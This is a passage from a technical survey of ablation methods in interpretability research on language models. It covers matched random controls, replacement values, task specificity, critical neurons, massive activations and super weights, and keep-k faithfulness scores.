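A matched control should have the same number of components as the set under test, since removing more usually does more harm. The components should come from the same layers because damage to an early layer affects the input to every later one. They should also be of the same types because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and does far more than a single head.

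Matching by type matters a great deal when a ranking favours one type. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks were only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of the sets their methods selected. They therefore drew control sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and counted only the extra damage:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the chosen set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

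By this measure, the chosen components mattered for most tasks but much less for a Boolean logic task, even though many of the same components ranked highest on every example of that task. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the components matter.

Sometimes too few components remain to form a matched control. One selection method chose sets that were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks in the two Gemma 2 models. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks, so if the chosen set contains 20 of them, at most six remain for the control.

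The study by Studdiford and Lupyan shows why random controls should be matched by layer. Removing their abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match with human answers less than removing random heads did. But the abstraction-sensitive heads tend to be in later layers than the content-sensitive ones, and the random heads could come from any layer, so part of the difference could be due to depth. Comparing each group with random heads drawn from the same layers would show how much.

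### How many random sets

The drop may vary widely from one random set to another, so a single set can be a misleading control. Bair and colleagues found that removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points on average, with a standard deviation nearly as large. Removing their top five heads lowered the score by about 40 points, which is clearly a larger drop, but a 12-point drop would have been hard to distinguish from the effect of removing random heads.

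If b of R random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the usual p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{R + 1}$$

If ablating a chosen set causes a larger drop than ablating any of five random sets, the p-value is still 0.17. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets, and more if the researcher tests several chosen sets.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied this to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They ranked its heads in 12 ways by how much attention each paid to the relevant part of an image, and kept the top 100 from each ranking. In one test, they forced these heads to attend to either the right or the wrong quarter of a picture and measured the difference in the right answer's probability. The best of the 12 sets scored 0.17. Individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84,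 and none of the 12 sets did significantly better than its controls. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set, so their results could have depended heavily on which heads were drawn.

In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image. For the two most important sets, the right answer's probability fell by 0.116 and 0.126 more than it did when the picture didn't match the question. Across 250 random sets for each, this difference averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The spread across random sets was much narrower than in the first test, even though the model and the kind of control were the same, and a researcher could not have known this without drawing many sets.

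### When random components are too easy to beat

A narrow spread among the random sets' scores is also a problem, because almost any effect will exceed it. In another version of the second test, where the largest possible score was 0.716, two of the chosen sets scored only 0.004 and 0.001, yet each beat all 100 of its random sets. The heads in these two sets had almost no effect on the answer, despite p-values of 0.01.

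Random neurons are an especially weak control because most neurons do almost nothing on a given prompt. In the additive example with 20 large contributions among 6,020 components, about 94% of random sets of 20 contain none of the large ones. A larger drop than these sets cause shows that the chosen components aren't typical, but not that they are unusual among components active on the same prompts.

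A stronger control uses components that resemble the chosen ones in some way that might explain the damage. For neurons, these could be others from the same layers with similar activation levels, or the ones ranked just below the top k. Kadir and Sonntag drew random heads that also attended to images about as much as the important ones, and ablating the important sets still caused a larger drop. Ablating the 100 heads that attended most to images had no measurable effect, so attention to the image was not a good guide to causal importance.

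Other controls used groups of heads that were likely to do general damage, such as every head in three neighbouring layers, or 400 random heads. Blocking these heads' attention to the image scored 0.025 at most, compared with about 0.125 for the strongest chosen set. A further test checked that the groups could do damage at all by blocking the same heads' attention to the text of a question that needed no image. Accuracy on that question dropped a lot for most of the groups.

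A random control can also be hard to beat if a researcher removes enough components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the 1% of units most responsive to grammatical errors and replaced their activations with an average value. Accuracy on new sentence pairs fell by 7.88% on average, but it fell by 5.82%, about three-quarters as much, when the units were chosen at random.

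Even a strong matched control shows only that the chosen components matter more than their peers for one behaviour. The next section covers whether they matter just as much for other tasks, or keep the whole model working.

### Heads that match known gene regulation

A ranking can also do worse than random. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer that processes the genes active in a cell much as a language model processes words. Biologists hoped its attention patterns would show which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links, and zeroed the highest-ranked ones.

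The output measure was how well attention scores predicted which genes would respond when experimenters suppressed one of 280 other genes. On this measure, chance is 0.5 and the intact model scored 0.704. The table shows how far the model's score fell.

| Heads removed | Best match to known regulation | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

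None of the falls in the middle column was statistically significant, but those for 10 and 20 random heads were. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less causally important than random ones. But removing 50 random heads did much less damage than removing 20, which suggests the result depends on which heads were drawn. In a separate test of the top five heads, only one of three random sets made a significant difference.

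Another possible problem is that the score may be measured from layer 13's attention, before the later components have acted. Removing every head in layer 14 changed the score by exactly zero, and so did removing the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15. Such large ablations should change at least the last decimal place of anything the model computes afterwards. Removing the MLP block in layer 8, which comes before layer 13's attention, did lower the score. The intact model's score of 0.704 is also the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13.

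If so, no later component could have affected the result. The match with known regulation is strongest in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads were probably where removing them couldn't change the result, whereas the random sets included earlier heads. Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model's internal state, and found that flattening the attention of the ten top-ranked heads changed the final output 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads.

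The study still gives no sign that heads matching TRRUST have a special role in predicting these responses, but it doesn't show that they matter less than random heads. Showing that would require many layer-matched sets and a measurement after the last ablated layer. A positive control, meaning an ablation already known to damage the behaviour, would also help, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive one.

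### What to put in the component's place

The size of a drop also depends on what replaces the missing output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, divides a head's output on prompt x into its average μ and a part δ(x) that varies with the prompt:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

A component's output on a prompt x is its mean output across prompts plus a deviation δ(x). Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only δ(x), and resample ablation replaces δ(x) with δ(x′) from another prompt x′. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers depend on that vector. Zeroing the head could ruin the model's output, which would show that the model needs the vector. Mean ablation would change almost nothing, because the model doesn't need any information the head carries about the particular prompt.

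This could matter for Huang's result because three of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first layer, where Chen and colleagues found heads that seem to make a large, roughly constant contribution to every prediction. Huang used only zero ablation and lists mean ablation as a check still to do.

Zero may also be a value that the model never encountered in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. The average can have the same problem, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If a neuron's activation is 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest, its average is 0, a value that never occurs. Resampling uses a value the model does produce, but in the task with Alice and Bob it may insert evidence for a different name.

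Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of damage spoofing. An ablation deletes information about the current prompt, but the replacement can also make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or give later layers a contradictory mixture. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

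$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{loss}\big(\text{model with output } a,\ \text{intact model}\big)\Big]$$

Gradient descent, starting from the component's average output, finds the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants that each do at least as much damage.

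The comparison covers the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the task with Alice and Bob. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking agrees with that of counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Typical damage, as a multiple of optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
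|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.590 |
| Output on a random prompt | 5.6 | 0.828 |
| Average output | 3.0 | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

For the typical component, replacing its output with the optimal constant instead of zero avoids about 89% of the damage, even though the constant carries no information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute all of this avoidable damage to spoofing, but it also includes the loss of anything the component does the same way on every prompt, which a constant can supply. For example, if a head only signals that a name comes next, and a name comes next in every prompt, the optimal constant can replace the head's output, and the head's measured importance will be close to zero. Optimal ablation therefore measures the value of information that differs between prompts, and its results depend on which prompts the researcher includes. It also takes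 a lot of compute to produce a top-k curve this way, because the best constants depend on which other components are missing.

The choice of replacement often changes large effects less than it changes rankings. When Bair and colleagues removed the top five heads for GSM8K from Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and found that the first layer's MLP block mattered most for recalling facts, whether the replacement was zero, the average or a value from another prompt. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

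Agreement between zero and mean ablation is less reassuring when a model's average activations are close to zero, because the two methods are then almost the same intervention. This was the case in five of the seven models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, where the results of the two methods had correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

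The choice of ablation method can also change how components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations identify the backup heads in the task with Alice and Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation.

Using the same kind of replacement for the control set removes part of the problem, since the random components then cause some spoofing too. Some of it remains if zero ablation also produced the ranking. Components whose usual output is far from zero change the most when zeroed, so they are more likely to reach the top k, and a random set will contain fewer of them. Choosing control components with outputs of similar typical size, or ranking with one replacement and testing with another, would help separate the two effects.

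## Whether the drop is specific to the behaviour

A set of components can be necessary for one behaviour because the model needs it for everything. Ablating the set then does much more damage than ablating a matched random set, but we learn little about how the model produces that behaviour.

Researchers can check for general damage by ablating the same components and testing the model on other tasks. When Bair and colleagues removed their five GSM8K heads from Qwen-2.5-7B, its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. This comparison is harder to interpret when the model can barely do the second task, as in Huang's test with addition. Li and Subramani instead keep the task fixed and ablate different components.

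### The specificity gap

Suppose a researcher has found one set of components for each of n tasks. Write drop_A(S) for the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating set S. The specificity gap is the damage to A from ablating its own set, minus the average damage to A from ablating the other tasks' sets:

$$\text{gap}(A) = \text{drop}_A(S_A) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \ne A} \text{drop}_A(S_B)$$

Suppose ablating the addition set lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating a matched random set lowers it by 5. The addition set clearly passes the random control. But if ablating the sets for the other tasks lowers accuracy on addition by 58 points on average, the addition set's effect is only 2 points larger.

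Accuracy can't fall below zero, which limits the gap when ablations are severe. If ablating a task's own set lowers the average margin from 3 to −7 and ablating the other sets lowers it to −2, accuracy is probably close to zero in both cases. The accuracy gap is then close to zero too, even though ablating the task's own set lowered the margin twice as much.

### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani measured the gap on two-digit addition, true-or-false expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and the task with Alice and Bob. They also used multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B.

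Components were scored with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the original prompt and an altered one, so a near-zero gradient at one point is less likely to hide an effect. RelP changes the rules for passing credit backwards through the model.

For each example of a task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of components. A task's set contains the components kept for at least half of its examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's top components that belong to this set. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with individual MLP neurons. They measured every drop on held-out examples.

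| Components and method | Median reuse | Extra damage over a matched control | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

(The extra damage is a percentage of the intact model's accuracy. The gaps are in percentage points.)

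Mostly the same heads and MLP blocks rank highly across examples of a task, but ablating another task's set does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. For neurons, ablating the task's own set does far more damage than ablating another task's, but only about 4% of an example's top neurons belong to the task's own set, which makes it harder to treat that set as a mechanism.

With RelP, the gap was about 13 points in both Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three, so the average of 5.4 points doesn't describe any of the five models well.

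### Why sets of heads and MLP blocks overlap

The sets for different tasks contain many of the same components. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two sets share divided by the number of distinct components across both. For heads and MLP blocks chosen by EAP-IG, the overlap between two tasks averaged 0.56.

Much of this overlap was unavoidable. Ten percent of the components in Gemma 2 2B is about 24, and on a typical example EAP-IG chose MLP blocks for at least 20 of them. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two sets that each contain 21 must share at least 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition set includes all 28 MLP blocks. Zeroing every MLP block would ruin almost any task, whether or not some of the blocks do work specific to addition.

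Bair and colleagues found much more specific damage, but they removed five heads and no MLP blocks, so these results don't contradict theirs. Smaller sets can also be more specific in Li and Subramani's models. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of heads and MLP blocks, the addition set was specific in most models.

They also split each pair of sets into components shared by both tasks and components unique to one, this time counting only those that ranked highly on every example. Ablating the addition-only components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, ablating the components unique to a task harmed other tasks at least about as much as that task.

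Seventeen components appeared in the EAP-IG sets for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads. One head, in layer 4, is an attention sink, meaning that most of its attention goes to a token that carries little information about the text. It gave 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker and under 10% to the body of the prompt. A second head, in layer 15, gave 74% to the body and often concentrated on whatever the task was about, such as the digits in addition problems or the names in the task with Alice and Bob. So a head can process the details of a task without being specific to that task.

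Two tasks can share important components because the model needs those components for nearly everything, so overlap alone doesn't show that the model uses the same method for both. Even addition and science questions share components. Earlier studies took overlap as evidence of a shared method. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that two tasks in GPT-2 medium had 78% of their important heads in common.

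### How specific the neuron sets are

The neuron gaps are averages over tasks with very different results. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on the colour questions and both science sets. Ablating another task's neurons removed 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks, so even the neuron sets did considerable damage to other tasks. The other two tasks showed no gap. The model got only 51% of the true-or-false expressions right before ablation, which is no better than guessing, so it had little ability for ablation to damage.

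The sets also differ in size, which affects the gap. In the same model, the set for the harder science questions has about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' sets average about 2,600. Removing the smaller set still hurt performance on those questions more than removing the larger ones did, which is good evidence of specificity. The colour set has about 6,900 neurons, while the others average about 1,200, so part of its gap may come from removing more neurons.

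On the task with Alice and Bob, ablating the neuron set had no effect on accuracy, likely because the components that matter differ between examples. Li and Subramani found evidence for this when they repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features, which are patterns of activation found by a separate network. They ablated the 256 features that ranked highly on at least half of the examples, and the model still got every name right. When they ablated the top 10% of features for each example, the correct name's log-probability fell by 12 to 20 nats.

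They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The comparison is slightly unfair because an example's top 10% contains over a thousand features. Still, choosing components because they recur may leave out the ones that determine the answer on each prompt.

The choice of ranking method also affects which components are selected. For the same task, the sets found by EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. The sets of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more than this. The contrast between the two kinds of component appeared with both methods, but the models had at most 4 billion parameters and none of the tasks required a long answer.

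### A few neurons that every task needs

Qin and colleagues provide an extreme example of general damage. They looked for what they call critical neurons by adding random noise to a 30-token passage 100 times and ranking neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting with the top-ranked neuron, they then set neurons to zero one after another, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons in the 21 models they tested.

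In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B it took three. Qin and colleagues asked the model for the capital of France and recorded the probability of "Paris":

| Neurons removed | Probability of "Paris" | Log-probability | Rank among all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.46 | −0.78 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.000005 | −12.2 | 30,698 |

The second removal lowers the log-probability by about 0.5 and the third by over 11, so the collapse is not just an effect of plotting probabilities. With these three neurons missing, the model answers every question, including "What is 2 + 2?", with a string of backslashes. Someone studying only factual recall could easily mistake them for the place where the model stores the capital of France.

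The damage was equally general in the three largest models tested on benchmarks. Their scores fell to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, maths, factual questions, coding and following instructions. The specificity gap between any two of these benchmarks is therefore zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the model has lost the relevant knowledge. One of the benchmarks has ten options per question, so random guessing would score about 10%. But Qin and colleagues accepted only answers in the exact form "The answer is (X)", so a model that writes backslashes scores zero.

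The size of the collapse varies widely too. Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B. The abstract links this rise to a 72-billion-parameter model, but perplexity in that model rose from about 10 to 22,400. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 45 neurons raised it from 7.4 to only 101.

### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that are highly active on every kind of task. They used four prompts (general knowledge, maths, coding and a maths problem in Chinese) and selected neurons that were among the most active in their part of the model on all four. In this paper, a neuron can be a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention blocks. When they repeated the search with other prompts, they found mostly the same neurons.

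They call these keystone neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 of them, or 0.0072% of the total by their count. Setting them to zero reduced the model's scores on all four benchmarks to zero, and several controls did much less damage:

- Removing 90 random neurons left the scores almost unchanged, even when all 90 came from the same type of weight matrix.
- Removing the same number of neurons with unusually large weights lowered the maths score from 50% to 30% and the general knowledge score from 71% to 68%.
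- Matching the collapse with random neurons took about 144,000 of them, or 1,600 times as many.

Large weights accounted for more of the damage in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where removing neurons selected by weight cut the maths score from 75% to 11%. Ji and colleagues didn't compare the keystone neurons with others that were about as active but less consistent across tasks, which would have been a stronger control.

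Some results suggest that ablation damaged the models' ability to produce usable answers more than their knowledge of language. Removing 126 keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B reduced its maths score from 94% to zero, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, an increase in average loss of about 0.2 nats per token. The model could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its score on four-option general knowledge questions also fell to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing.

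Keystone neurons and critical neurons are probably not the same. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, removing three critical neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 1.8 million, while removing 69 keystone neurons raised perplexity on different text only to 66. The keystone set probably doesn't contain all three critical neurons, though the definitions of a neuron also differed. If so, more than one small set of neurons can break the same model when removed.

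### Stored ability or a working range

Qin and colleagues attribute the collapse they observed to a loss of semantic information, and Ji and colleagues describe keystone neurons as a backbone that supports the model's abilities. On this view, the neurons carry information that the model needs for language. But they might instead keep activations in the range that later layers learned to work with during training, in which case removing them would disable abilities that depend on billions of other weights.

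Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average, can show whether the model needs that output to vary with the input or needs only a constant. If the model still works normally, a constant was enough. This test was decisive in an earlier study of individual activations.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, there are at most four of these massive activations in a text. They always occur in the same two dimensions, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues replaced them in the layer where they first appear:

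| Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of typical-sized activations to zero did no harm. The averages came from a different collection of text, so they held no information about the test passages. LLaMA2-7B depends on these activations being large, but it doesn't use them to distinguish one text from another.

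Later attention heads direct most of their attention to the tokens with massive activations. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, and these tokens seem to receive the weight in that case. Sun and colleagues also trained models with adjustable constants built into the attention blocks, and these models didn't develop massive activations. A model can therefore learn language without them if it has another source of constants.

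### One weight out of seven billion

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced massive activations to individual weights. Setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero cut average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity on web text from 7 to 764. Removing 7,000 other large weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

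Super weights are in the matrix that writes an MLP block's output to the residual stream, usually in an early layer. Qin and colleagues found most of their critical neurons in the same type of matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight writes to dimension 2533, one of the two dimensions where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%.

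Without its super weight, Llama-7B favours words and punctuation that are common in any text. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%. The damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9%. It behaves more like a model that can't use the context than one that has lost a particular fact.

The constant explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering 42% of what the model had lost. The 42% figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places even though perplexity was still 476. Those two scores may be copying errors, and the recovery on the other five benchmarks is about 31%. The weight also affects the same dimension at every other token, which may account for some of the remaining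 damage.

A large weight isn't necessarily a super weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B depend on their super weights, but found that zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm. A small ablation can still cause a collapse in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Qin and colleagues raised perplexity from 12 to 401 by removing 11 neurons.

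### Why size can matter more than sign

Normalisation could explain why a few large numbers matter so much. Before each block, LLaMA2-7B divides the 4,096 numbers at a position by their root mean square. At the first token, the two massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical number has a size of 0.2. The divisor is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096}} \approx 46$$

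and a typical number shrinks to about 0.004. Without the massive activations, the divisor is roughly 0.2 and a typical number becomes about 1. The rest of the vector is then over 200 times larger than the next block would normally receive.

Halving the massive activations also halves the divisor used in normalisation, so the largest number after normalisation is still about 55 and the next block receives nearly the same input as before. Reversing the signs of the massive activations keeps the divisor the same but points the vector in nearly the opposite direction.

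Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of their critical neurons by various factors, which gives some evidence on whether a similar explanation applies to those neurons. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3.9 million | 21,948 |
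| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Reversing the sign of the neurons' values did far less damage than setting the values to zero. If positive and negative values had opposite meanings, reversing them should have been at least as harmful. The size of the values therefore seems to matter more than their sign, which favours the working-range explanation.

Normalisation alone can't explain the whole table, because the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B would still dominate the vector even at 30% of their usual size. The collapse between 0.5 and 0.3 suggests that these neurons also have to exceed some threshold, perhaps to counteract a fixed contribution from elsewhere in the model.

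Qin and colleagues ran several tests to rule out numerical causes, but the tests don't rule out the possibility that the network only works when its inputs are within a certain range of sizes. The collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision, so rounding didn't cause it. Inputs of the wrong size, though, would make a network fail at any precision. The model also collapsed when they removed normalisation from one layer at a time, but the remaining layers were still normalising.

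The paper also reports a test in which the ablation changed the normalisation values by exactly zero on average in each of three models. This is hard to reconcile with a collapse in the output. The test may have measured something that ablation can't change, such as the learned weights of the normalisation step.

### Why constants failed for keystone neurons

The best evidence against the working-range explanation comes from Ji and colleagues. They replaced the keystone neurons' activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their average over a response or their value at the first generated token. Both replacements reduced all four benchmark scores to zero, as zeroing the activations had. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the neurons' exact activations at each token.

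This conclusion is surprising because Ji and colleagues also found that keystone neurons vary relatively little from token to token, so replacing their activations with an average should change little. Token position may explain the result. Sun and colleagues gave each massive activation its own average, including the one at the first token of the text. Ji and colleagues used averages over the generated response, which doesn't include the start of the prompt. If they applied these averages to the prompt as well, they may have replaced a massive activation with an ordinary one, which would be similar to removing it. Alternatively, small variations in these neurons may matter.

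Ji and colleagues also trained only the weights of the keystone neurons. With 10,000 maths examples, this raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on one maths benchmark from 49.6% to 51.2%, while training all the weights lowered it to 31.4%. They interpret this as further evidence of the neurons' importance. However, they did not compare this with training an equally small random set of neurons, so the benefit could come from changing very few weights.

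A better test would replace the activation of each keystone or critical neuron with its average across prompts at the same position. If the models then worked normally, the neurons would be providing constants that the rest of the network needs. If the models still collapsed, the neurons' variation between prompts would matter, and researchers could test whether that variation carries information about language.

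## Keeping components instead of removing them

If ablating the top components destroys a behaviour, the model needs them, but it may need the other components just as much. A removal curve can't show whether it does, because the behaviour can collapse in the same way whether the top twenty components produce it alone or only alongside thousands of others. Once the behaviour is gone, ablating the remaining components does no further visible damage. A keep-k curve comes from the reverse experiment, which leaves the top k components in place and ablates the rest.

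The two experiments can give very different impressions of the same model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models with up to 4 billion parameters distinguish living from non-living things. It ablated edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges brought the behaviour below 0.1 on a scale where the intact model scores 1. Yet the sets of edges that could reproduce the behaviour on their own were often large and spread widely through the model. The paper describes a "compact necessary core", which is a fair description if it isn't taken to mean that 20 edges are enough to produce the behaviour.

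### Faithfulness

The usual score for a keep-k test is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside language models, define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the output measure, normally a difference between two logits. Its value is m(C) when the experimenter keeps only the set C (often called a circuit), m(N) in the intact model, and m(∅) with everything ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the kept set matches the intact model on this measure, and 0 means it gives the same value as ablating everything.

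In the earlier example with 20 large contributions and 6,000 small ones, the margin is 3 in the intact model and −7 with every component removed. Keeping only the 20 large ones gives a margin of −3, which is a faithfulness of 0.4. Keeping only the 6,000 small ones gives a margin of −1, which is a faithfulness of 0.6. The prediction is wrong in both cases because the answer overtakes its rival here only when faithfulness passes 0.7.

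Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, put removal on the same scale:

$$\text{share lost}(C) = \frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where N \ C is the model without C. For the 20 large contributions, the share lost is also 0.4. The two scores always agree when contributions add, so in that case a keep-k curve contains nothing new for someone who already has the complete removal curve in logits. When components interact, the scores come apart. The OR and AND pairs from the section on redundancy are the extreme cases:

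| How the two components combine | Faithfulness when keeping one | Share lost when removing one |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one is enough (OR) | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 0 | 1 |

Either member of an OR pair is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, while an AND pair needs both members. For any set, faithfulness minus the share lost equals the negative of the interaction between the set and everything else, divided by m(N) − m(∅). The animacy edges are closer to the AND case, because a few are necessary but only many together are sufficient.

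### Scores above 1 and misleading successes

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because ablating everything outside the kept set also removes components that work against the answer. Suppose some components add 5 to the margin, others subtract 2, and the margin is zero with everything ablated. The intact model's margin is then 3. Keeping only the supporting components gives a margin of 5, so faithfulness is 5/3, or about 1.67.

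For the same reason, keeping an unimportant set can give a good score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how Llama models adapt to languages with little training data, kept selected attention heads and zeroed the rest. In the 3-billion-parameter model, keeping only a control group of "near-zero" heads preserved accuracy better on several languages than keeping any other group, yet removing these heads did much less damage than removing the selected ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, keeping random heads also worked well, although removing them had little effect. The paper suggests that the heads may be redundant, or that zeroing the others may have removed interference. Keep-k results therefore need matched controls as much as top-k results do.

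An average faithfulness of 1 can also be misleading. If a kept set of components doubles the logit difference on half the prompts and reduces it to zero, the fully ablated level, on the rest, its average faithfulness is 1 even though it doesn't match the intact model on any prompt.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets a stricter standard, under which the important components must reproduce the output with any combination of the other components present, not only with all the others removed. Suppose one component adds 2 to the margin and another subtracts 2. Ablating both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant in an ordinary keep-k test. Ablating only one shifts the margin by 2, so both are important under the stricter standard. In models like Oskin's, where most contributions cancel, the choice of standard could greatly change how many components count as important.

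### Scoring a whole keep-k curve

Mueller and colleagues didn't want their comparison of methods to depend on one choice of k, so they summarise the whole curve with two areas. With k as the fraction of edges kept, these are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well the kept edges perform across all circuit sizes. It rises when they outperform the intact model, so it favours methods that find edges supporting the answer. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures how far their performance departs from the intact model's in either direction, and 0 is the best score. To score well on CMD, a method must also keep the edges that oppose the answer. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding what promotes a behaviour and CMD for explaining everything the model does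 to produce it.

In practice they measure faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and join the points with straight lines. On GPT-2 small and the task with Alice and Bob, a random ranking has a CMD of 0.75. A curve that stays at zero up to 50% of the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1 at 100% would have the same score, which suggests that a random half of the model recovers almost none of the behaviour. The best methods score 0.02 or 0.03.

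These scores reveal little about the leading components, because they measure area on a linear axis. The three largest sizes have 85% of the weight, while the four sizes up to 1% of the edges together have about 1.4%. A method that recovered nothing until it kept 5% of the edges, and matched the model perfectly from then on, would have a CMD of 0.034, close to the best scores on GPT-2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the same criticism. In one of their comparisons, on Qwen3-1.7B, CPR and CMD both gave a better score to a curve that rose late and overshot 1 than to one that rose early. They propose measuring the area on a logarithmic axis, which gives small sets much more weight.

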